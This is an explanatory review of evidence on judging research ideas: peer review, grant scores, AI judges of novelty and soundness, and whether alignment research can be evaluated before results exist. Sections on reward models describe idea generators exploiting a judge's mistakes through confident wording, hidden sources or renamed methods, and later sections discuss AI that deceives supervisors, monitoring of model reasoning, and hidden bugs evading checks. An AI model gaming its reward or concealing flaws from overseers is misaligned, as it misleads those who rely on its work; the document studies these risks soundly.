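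In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how experts score novel proposals, which, unlike papers, don't yet have results. They took over the first round of a grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

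A proposal's novelty was measured as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. In the simplest model, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty.

Boudreau and colleagues randomized who read which proposal, but they could not make a proposal more novel while keeping everything else the same. The experiment is therefore not a randomized test of bias against novelty, although it is often described as one. The analysis controlled for length, topic and the author's record, which left 689 scores. The researchers also acknowledge that novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, and nobody followed up the projects to find out.

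The randomization gives firm evidence about how expertise affects scores. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own specialty, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. But in Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own. Both findings can be true, since specialists may judge work in their field more harshly and still favor conclusions like their own.

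Averaging reviewers' scores can put novel proposals at a further disadvantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that such proposals are less likely to get consistently high ratings. For example, a proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 3 averages 7.7 and loses to one with three 8s, even though two reviewers thought the first proposal was outstanding.

### What happened to rejected manuscripts

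Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so researchers can check whether a journal made a mistake. They have done this for 1,008 manuscripts submitted in the early 2000s to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals accepted 62 of them. In all, 808 were eventually published somewhere, and the rest went unpublished or changed beyond recognition.

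The reviewers did reasonably well overall, since papers they liked more tended to be cited more. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

This result is less surprising than it looks because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had picked 62 of the 808 published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result therefore gives no evidence that editors were either skilled at spotting the very best papers or prejudiced against them. Editors may also have knowingly rejected some good papers. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, said that an excellent biotechnology paper might not suit a journal for practising doctors.

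Ecology journals seem to misjudge few promising papers. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the submission history of 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later gained more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. The true error rate may be higher, because most authors resubmitted to less prominent journals, where a paper of the same quality tends to attract fewer citations. The survey also left out manuscripts that authors abandoned.

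*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a similar pattern at one journal of computer simulation. Articles in the journal received 34 citations on average, while manuscripts that it rejected and other journals published received 14.

### Do grant scores predict results?

For untested ideas, the record of grant reviewers is more relevant than that of journals. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where a lower number is better. Economists compared the scores of 137,215 grants it funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

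Applications that reviewers scored better tended to produce better results, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions. Scores one standard deviation (about ten points) worse were associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1%, and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers therefore knew something about the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' careers alone. The scores were most informative among the best-rated grants, so reviewers can do more than weed out bad work.

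*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

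The two analyses differ mainly in whether they test the scores on averages across many grants or on individual grants. In Fang and colleagues' data, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant scored at 15 would be expected to have 96 fewer than one scored at 5, a third of the overall average of 291. But citations varied enormously between grants, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 96 is easy to see in the averages of thousands of grants but almost invisible when comparing two.

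Both conclusions are therefore right, but for different users. An agency that funded the better-scoring half of these grants would get roughly 45 more citations per grant than if it chose at random, which adds up over thousands of grants. A laboratory choosing between two strong proposals would learn almost nothing from a difference of a few points in their scores.

Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a validity of about 0.1, the measure used for reviewers' ratings of AI ideas. We would expect a higher figure for all applications, since this one leaves out the weaker ones. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell stronger applications from weaker ones to some extent over the full range. But their figure may also be inflated, because they could not adjust for the year of the award. Citations per paper rose over the period while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants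 would tend to have both better scores and more citations.

Neither analysis covers rejected applications. The closest evidence comes from the roughly 1% of funded grants that scored worse than 50, for which NIH staff had made exceptions. They did better than expected from their scores, but staff probably chose them because they saw something the panel had missed. These grants are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of other applications with poor scores.

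### Fields after a leading scientist dies

A field's choice of directions may also depend on who leads it. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The study compared these scientists' narrow subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

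After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers had made up for the loss. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little work in the subfield before. They drew on different literature and seldom cited the star's work, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited.

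The stars don't seem to have kept others out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Newcomers also entered fields more slowly when the star's collaborators still held such positions.

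This is good evidence that biomedical subfields leave some productive work undone for reasons unrelated to its merit. Nobody proposed that work while the star was alive, so no reviewer rejected it. The result is weaker evidence for Planck's remark, because the newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions and mostly did not overturn accepted findings. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

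### Why famous rejections don't give an error rate

People remember Karikó's rejected grant applications because her idea worked. Reviewers at the time also rejected many other applications with similar weaknesses, but few people talk about those.

| | Good idea | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, then pursued anyway | Becomes a famous rejection | Fails and is soon forgotten |
| Rejected and dropped | Nobody finds out | Nobody finds out |

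Two different error rates are easy to confuse:

share of good ideas missed = good ideas rejected / all good ideas

share of rejections that were mistakes = good ideas rejected / all ideas rejected

Famous rejections add only to the numerator of each rate. The two rates can differ widely. The medical journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, but those papers made up less than 2% of the roughly 750 that they rejected and other journals published. Anyone who wrote one of the 14 had good reason to complain, even though almost every rejection was harmless.

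The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem because many projects fall into it. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. Suppose reviewers reject 1,000 proposals, and researchers drop 400 and continue with 600, of which 12 succeed. The reviewers made at least 12 mistakes. If the dropped ideas were as good as the others, the reviewers made 8 more. If researchers without money or a permanent job had to drop the most unusual ideas, and 10% of the 400 would have worked, the reviewers made 40 more. The visible record would show the same 12 successes in either case.

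Time-split tests have the same limitation. A funder could partly address this by funding a random sample of the proposals it would normally reject and comparing them with its other projects. With enough projects, it could estimate how often reviewers reject work that succeeds within a few years. It would still miss work that takes longer to succeed. For example, a funder that backed continental drift in 1926 and checked the results ten years later would have recorded a failure.

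## Can AI systems learn to judge research ideas?

Trained AI judges can predict fairly well which papers will be cited more and, less certainly, which of two methods will work better. They are much less reliable at telling whether an idea is new or whether a plan can test it. Training could help because published papers record far more outcomes than any researcher sees in a career.

Without such training, models matched experts' preferences only modestly, both in the TASTE benchmark and in Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists.

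### Novelty verdicts that change with the wording

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six AI judges on novelty. The team, led from the Hebrew University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had a model search reviews of 2026 submissions to ICLR for comments on originality. It then kept two extreme groups of papers:

- 154 accepted papers with scores in the top tenth of their research area, which most reviewers called original and none called unoriginal
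- 145 rejected papers with scores in the bottom tenth, which most reviewers called unoriginal and none called original.

The team removed results from the abstracts so that they read like ideas. It also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed that each was less novel than the paper it was paired with. To check this assumption, a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from, and chose the human idea every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge of pairs, had got 25 of the 30 wrong.

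Each judge compared every pair six times, three times in each order, and an even split counted as a wrong answer. In one version of the instructions, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they didn't mention the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included an AI idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

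A score below 50% may be no worse than guessing here. A judge that flipped a coin six times for each pair would score only about 34%, because it would split evenly on 31% of pairs and even splits don't count as correct. But the judges are unstable even if some of the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

GPT-5.4 was steadier than Opus 4.6 on human papers but less steady on AI ideas. When both ideas were human, the same change in wording moved Opus 4.6's judgments by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. A laboratory that tests judges on published papers may therefore choose the wrong one for AI proposals.

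The usual remedies helped little. Showing the judges related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points and sometimes lowered it. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but decided it wasn't after seeing a separate paper on each concept. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest plain instructions, although they cost up to 32 times as much.

When asked to judge whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference, Opus 4.6 scored 81 on human papers and 89 when the weaker ideas came from AI. Guessing would score about 50, and a perfect judge would score 100. But these ideas came from opposite extremes, and most proposals lie somewhere in between. When the team used AI judges to compare two idea-writing models, changing the wording of the instructions moved the share of wins by up to 29 points. A reported gain in novelty smaller than that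 could therefore come from the choice of instructions.

A sensible explanation doesn't make a model's verdict more trustworthy. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that models often reached different verdicts from human experts, although they gave similar reasons.

### Unsound plans that AI judges approve

A plan is unsound if its experiments can't properly test its hypothesis, for example because the comparison is unfair or the measure doesn't fit the claim. Ho and colleagues collected 1,099 ICLR submissions that reviewers had scored clearly high or clearly low for soundness. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. Twelve AI judges then classified the plans.

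On average, the judges approved 91.8% of the sound plans but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 36.2% for sound plans and 19.9% for unsound ones. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the judges tell sound plans from unsound ones, barely changed, from 18 points to 16.

The reviewers had read whole papers, so good results may have made some plans look sounder than they were. To avoid this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The AI judges still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers found unsound.

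Ho and colleagues do not report how accurate people are at this task, but their percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the original reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. The next table gives a rough comparison of people and models, treating the reviewers' verdicts as correct for both.

| On the same 327 proposals | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
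| Researchers who saw only the plan | 8% | 58% | 50 points |
| Average AI judge, standard instructions | 65% | 84% | 18 points |
| Average AI judge, strict instructions | 16% | 27% | 11 points |
| Best AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard) | 46% | 83% | 38 points |

The researchers were stricter than most of the AI judges and much better at telling the groups apart. Part of their advantage may come from sharing the reviewers' preferences, since they work in the same field.

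AI judges can detect blatant mistakes. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, the share that GPT-5.4 approved fell from 77% to 1%. A laboratory could use such a judge to catch gross errors, but the judge's approval is weak evidence that a proposal has no subtler ones.

### Predicting which of two methods works

Labels for novelty and soundness rest on opinion, but an experiment can settle which of two methods works better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the one on weak-to-strong supervision, used 1,585 pairs of methods from conference papers. Given a goal and two methods tested in the same paper, the task was to say which method had done better on more of that paper's benchmarks.

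Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and let it search for related papers. The trained system chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for untrained GPT-4.1 with the search tool. The researchers consider the lower score no better than guessing, but they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two methods. The score may therefore slightly understate the untrained model's ability.

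The comparison with people was much smaller, covering 45 pairs. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing took part, with five judging each pair and spending about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because the best were picked after the results were known. With 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The result is good evidence that these experts found the task hard, but weaker evidence that the system is more accurate than they are.

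Wen and colleagues took several precautions against leaked answers and shortcuts:

- At least one method in every test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end, and the search tool returned only older papers.
- Papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a system could score well by always choosing the newer one. But accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won.
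- Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods made little difference.
- A model suggested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized methods. The system averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one, so shortcuts may explain some of its accuracy but not most of it.

The cleanest check used unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an established method and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). That is too few correct predictions to rule out guessing. Many ideas in that study had disappointing results, so always predicting that the established method would win might have been just as accurate.

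The published descriptions may also have made the main test easier. Researchers usually refine a method until it works before describing it in a paper, whereas an untested proposal describes a first attempt.

### How AI judges compare with a second expert

AI judges appear to do better when they rate overall quality. *IdeaScientist* compared AI judges with two experts on 50 proposals. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best AI judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *IdeaScientist* concludes that AI judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

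The comparison flatters the AI judges slightly, because an average of two experts is steadier than one expert's score. A third expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.56 would correlate with their average at

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2) = 0.63

The AI judges came fairly close to that. But nine systems wrote the proposals, so a judge could have achieved much of its correlation by telling strong systems from weak ones. Choosing among proposals from a single good system would be harder.

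*Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 expert votes on AI proposals and tested 14 AI judges against expert preferences. The judges matched the experts' choice on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time, with most in the low to mid 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste by long-term citations. They published their method for teaching it to a model in March 2026 and revised the paper in August. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, each with one paper that had clearly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper. In training, it received a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 for choosing the other.

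The best trained judge chose correctly on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Training helped small models more. One with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) rose from 58.1% to 77.3%.

The judges' training also helped beyond the original test. The best judge reached 83.1% accuracy on papers from 2025, after its training period, and 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had higher review scores. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The two main judges still beat their untrained versions by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same professor or covered similar topics, so famous names and popular subjects can't explain the whole gain.

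No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether the judge has better taste than a scientist. The judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which often report how well a method worked. Papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so the test on those papers measures early popularity rather than the long-term impact in Tong and colleagues' definition.

### The reward for a group of four ideas

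Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as a reward model for a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to highly cited papers. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the other ideas written for the same paper. In a group of four, that gives

reward = comparisons won / 3

Suppose a judge compares four ideas in pairs, and A is the best, followed by B, C and D. If the judge ranks them correctly, A wins all three of its comparisons and D wins none. But if D is the most confidently written and the judge scores confident writing as quality, D might win all three of its own.

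| Idea | Reward if the judge is right | Reward if the judge overrates D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Training subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, from each idea's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.37. An idea with a reward of 1 therefore gets a training signal of +1.34, and one with a reward of 0 gets −1.34. With the correct ranking, the model becomes more likely to write ideas like A and less likely to write ideas like D, the worst of the four. With the mistaken ranking, it learns to write more ideas like D.

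The average reward is always 0.5, because six comparisons produce six wins however good the ideas are. Four poor ideas earn the same set of rewards as four excellent ones, so the rewards don't show whether the model's ideas are improving. Tong and colleagues needed a separate test to measure that.

### What the idea generator's gains show

In that test, the trained model and its untrained version each proposed follow-ups to the same 200 papers. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had higher potential impact. The larger of two trained idea generators won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% on papers published after its training period.

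These gains show that training produced ideas that AI judges prefer, including judges not used in the training, but not that the ideas would work or attract citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and the main evaluation relied on AI judges rather than scientists.

They also repeated the training with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, before any citation training. That judge picked the more cited paper only 58.1% of the time, yet the resulting idea generator won 73.0% of its comparisons with the untrained version. Citation training raised the judge's accuracy by 19 points but the generator's win rate by only 8.5 points. Much of the generator's gain may therefore come from learning what language models in general rate highly.

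In Si and colleagues' execution study, winning over the judges was no guarantee of good results, even though those judges were human experts.

### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's real merit and an unrelated error, and each varies by about one point. The best-scoring of 100 ideas would then score about 3.5 points above average, but only about 1.8 of those points would come from merit. A laboratory that picked this idea would still gain, but only about half as much as the score would indicate.

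Training an idea generator against the same judge is riskier than using the judge to pick from a fixed set of ideas, because the generator can change how often each kind of error occurs. Sounding more confident is easier than finding a better idea, so if the judge favours confidence, confident ideas win their groups and the generator soon always writes that way. Once every idea in a group sounds equally confident, the tone no longer affects which idea wins. Nothing in the reward removes the tone, and training then favours whatever else the judge overrates.

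The actual quality of the ideas can fall if the tricks replace substance. For example, a judge might give a proposal a lower score for stating what result would refute it. The generator would then learn to leave such statements out, and its ideas would become harder to test.

Training a generator to score well with a judge can also teach it to conceal its sources. Li and Chen point out that a judge that reads only the final text can't tell which claims the writer checked against the literature, so it may reward a proposal that hides earlier work and penalize one that cites it. Gupta and Pruthi found AI proposals that had renamed each step of a published method, although the generator had not been trained this way.

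### Direct evidence from idea generation

The closest thing to direct evidence is *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which fitted reward models to individual tastes. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train a small idea generator for that rater.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Agreement with student 1 | Agreement with student 2 |
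|---|---|---|
| The same student | 77% | 80% |
| The other student | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

The students' tastes were much closer to each other than to Haiku's. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings was also given a literature review, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a lab that trains its generator on an AI judge's ratings may be giving it a taste that the lab's own researchers don't share.

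Gu and colleagues expected their generators to exploit the reward models with polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody had run, so they added two safeguards. One model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. A second model, the quality judge, deducted points for unfaithful claims, lack of novelty, poor feasibility, low significance and incoherence.

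They then removed one safeguard at a time from the generator trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, and asked Terra to compare the resulting ideas with those of the full system. Ideas from the version without the quality judge lost 69 of 76 comparisons. That version was trained mainly to score well on the reward model, which was supposed to imitate Terra's preferences. The losses are what one would expect if the generator had exploited the reward model's mistakes.

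It is not proof, because the full system had extra guidance from the quality judge and might have won for that reason alone. A stricter test would compare the unguarded generator with the same model before training and check whether Terra judged its ideas to be worse as their reward rose. Gu and colleagues also don't describe what was wrong with the losing ideas. Without the neutral rewriting, the generator lost 45 of 76 comparisons. That could be chance, so the evidence that confident wording misled this reward model is weak.

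There are few human judgments of *TIGER*. Two students preferred ideas from their own generators to ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be due to chance.

Simply picking the ideas that a judge likes best may cause a milder form of the problem. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had GPT-5.5 write five research questions from the background literature of a published paper. They compared the question with the best AI scores to the one the paper addressed. For 50 such pairs, two experts and two AI judges said which question was less obvious.

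| | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% |

The AI judges clearly overrated these questions by the experts' standard. The experts did not rate GPT-5.5's other questions, so it is unknown how much of the overrating came from picking the best of five.

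The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a gap in the literature but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Nobody has shown that training a generator against a judge of ideas leads to the opposite fault, proposals too broad to test, so that danger is only inferred.

Training on citations can also reward a judge for favouring fashionable topics. In one of the examples Tong and colleagues printed, the judge considers a paper's "Citation Momentum". But they did not measure whether their idea generator moved towards popular subjects.

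### Correcting the reward

Defenders of this kind of training reply that a laboratory can correct the reward with new human ratings, other judges and experimental results, so it doesn't have to trust one fixed judge.

New ratings help most if they cover the generator's current ideas, because a judge that was accurate on the original ideas may be inaccurate once the generator has been trained to get high scores from it. If people rate the current ideas and the laboratory retrains the judge on those ratings, tricks that raise the judge's scores but not the raters' should stop working. At the six minutes per proposal that Baig and colleagues allowed, another 2,000 ratings would take 200 hours. The new ratings would not correct errors that people also make, such as failing to notice a copied method.

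A cheaper check is to use judges that take no part in the training. If the reward keeps rising but these judges stop preferring the newer ideas, the generator is probably exploiting the judge used in training. The three models that voted on Tong and colleagues' ideas provide such a check. However, it misses the many errors that models share. Nine of the 12 judges that Ho and colleagues tested approved more than 70% of unsound plans, so a panel drawn from those nine would let most of the same flaws through.

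Carrying out ideas can expose errors that every judge shares. A laboratory could regularly test a random sample of the generator's current ideas, compare each with an established method, and check how often the judge had predicted the winner. It would need about 50 such comparisons to have a good chance of noticing a drop in the judge's accuracy from 77% to 60%. At 103 hours per project, these would take more than 5,000 hours, but far fewer if short experiments were informative. The laboratory could then use the results to train a judge like Wen and colleagues' system.

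Replacing the judge entirely with experiments creates a different problem. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model based on measured results, it converged on a few simple ideas. No judge had overrated these ideas, but they earned rewards reliably, and the training gave no incentive to try more ambitious ideas that were riskier.

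## Can good research be recognised when no result will come in time?

Laboratories sometimes have to act on research before any result can show whether it was right. The usual example is alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A laboratory may need to decide this year how to train a system it will finish in two years. It wants to know whether that system might deceive its supervisors, but only the finished system could show this. Baig and colleagues point out that researchers have no ground truth for such forecasts, which is why TASTE uses experts' preferences instead.

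People often settle technical disputes by seeing what fails. But the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to change course until it is too late. He therefore expects some of the most important questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

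### Is judging easier than producing?

Checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. If research is similar, a laboratory could leave most of the work to AI systems and spend its own time judging what they produce.

Jan Leike argued for this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. To show that judging can be easier than doing, he notes that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, even a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. Christiano goes further, calling verification "much, much easier than generation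 in virtually every domain" of research and development, though he gives little argument for this claim.

Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12. Yet two committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on whether it deserved a talk or spotlight.

The first figure supports his view. Committees that accepted papers at random would have agreed on about 65% of them, so the reviewers added information at about 1% of the cost of writing the papers. The second figure is much weaker evidence. In 2021 the two committees agreed on about 95% of papers, but random choices would have produced about 94% agreement. Nearly all of the agreement was on papers that neither committee had chosen for a talk or spotlight, and the lists of papers they did choose barely overlapped.

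NeurIPS reviewers could also see experimental results. Leike acknowledges that judging may be much harder without real-world feedback. If a reviewer can't run a piece of code for safety reasons, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### What a buyer fails to notice

John Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that buyers often overlook the flaws that matter. Someone whose desk and screen are badly positioned may get a sore neck and take a long time to work out why. Buyers don't check for such problems, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss important flaws in the same way, because they don't understand what they want well enough to know what to check.

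A bad outcome may not reveal the flaw either. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test repeatedly. If the product fails, the worker who made a connector doesn't know whether it caused the failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Christiano was answering, applies a similar objection to training. Suppose a foundation wrongly believes that advanced AI is decades away, and its judges keep giving essay prizes to people who reassure them. An AI trained on those verdicts will learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky asks what would make that AI tell the foundation that the judges are wrong.

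Some readers of Wentworth's post replied that he had attacked the wrong claim, since Christiano thinks judging is easier than producing, not that it is easy. A hidden flaw in a chair counts against Christiano's claim only if the owner could more easily have built a better chair. Another reader pointed out that producers have an advantage because they can stick to methods they understand, while a judge has to deal with whatever someone submits.

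Judging research can be much easier than producing it and still not be reliable enough. If a 12-hour review catches 60% of serious flaws, it may be an excellent use of a researcher's time but a poor basis for releasing a dangerous system. For Wentworth's argument to work, only one property has to be both essential for safety and hard to check. One reader replied that people can detect some simple forms of deception, and that this gives them evidence about how likely forms that are harder to detect are. That evidence helps, but it is weakest for the forms least like those already caught.

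### A proof, an experiment plan and a research agenda

Mathematical proofs fit Leike and Christiano's view best. A proof may take years to find, but a computer can check every step once someone has written it in a formal language. It checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Wentworth imagines receiving a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him. The proof would have to assume something about his values, and he doesn't understand them well enough to tell whether the assumption is right. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a safety theorem defines "harm" correctly, and whether the theorem was worth proving.

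Experiment plans are harder to judge, but a careful reader can find many faults before the experiment is run. In Ho and colleagues' study, researchers who saw only the plans rejected nearly all the unsound ones, but also many sound ones. Running the experiment can resolve some of the remaining doubts, but not whether a finding about today's models will hold for a system trained differently two years from now.

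A team can commit years to a research agenda that depends on a forecast. For example, an agenda might propose to catch dangerous behaviour by monitoring the reasoning that models write before they act. This will work only if future models still write reasoning that is readable and reflects what they do. A reviewer can check in an afternoon that the agenda is clear and cites the right work. But judging the forecast may take almost as much thought as making it, and the reviewer will still have only an opinion. A proof, by contrast, is usually much easier to check than to find.

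### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains such differences by how people can evaluate the work. He distinguishes three broad kinds:

- **"Number go up" research** tries to improve a clear measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text.
- **Normal science** raises vaguer questions, such as how to interpret a result, but researchers can test their answers with further experiments or mathematics.
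- **Conceptual research** includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. People can evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing.

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when others can't yet test it, regardless of how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because others could test its predictions. Early work on deceptive AI was theoretical, and researchers could test some of it only once models had improved. Such tests don't help people who have to make a decision before the results arrive.

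Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging empirical alignment research. Researchers can look inside AI models and repeat experiments at computer speed, which biologists can't do with living animals. He worries more about conceptual work, because disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries. Philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, but he doesn't find that very reassuring.

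A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found very different figures. They attributed the difference to a mistaken assumption behind one of the measurements. Someone who only collected more measurements might have concluded that biology is complicated and missed the error.

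This is a good objection to a sharp boundary between the two kinds of research. But readers could also see from the conflicting measurements that something was wrong. There may be no such sign when an assumption about a system that nobody has built is mistaken.

### Measuring conceptual reasoning

Although experts dispute the answers to many conceptual questions, they can still judge individual arguments, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use this to measure how well models reason without experiments. They built the index at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic. It combines three tests:

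| Test | What the model does | Items | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position, as experts have done | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be consistent | 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |

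Guessing at random would score 0. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an excellent judge of arguments could not match them perfectly. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

ACCoRD can catch faulty reasoning without an answer key. For example, a model that assigns a 30% probability to a future system deceiving its users can't consistently assign 40% to the system both deceiving them and avoiding detection. However, a model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

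LMCA is closer to judging research, but one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of its arguments, so a model's score mostly shows how well it predicts Cooper's opinions. Other researchers rated some of the arguments independently, and they agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. The ratings are therefore less likely to be merely personal, but people following the same detailed rubric may still make the same mistakes.

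Judging arguments may also be a different skill from choosing projects. Opus 5 led the index but performed near chance on TASTE, though TASTE is small, so luck could explain part of the difference. A project with sound arguments behind it can also be less useful than another.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

A judge's task depends on who makes the proposal. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose checks catch an employee's innocent programming mistakes but would miss bugs the employee had tried to hide. If the manager has good reason to trust the employee, those checks may be enough.

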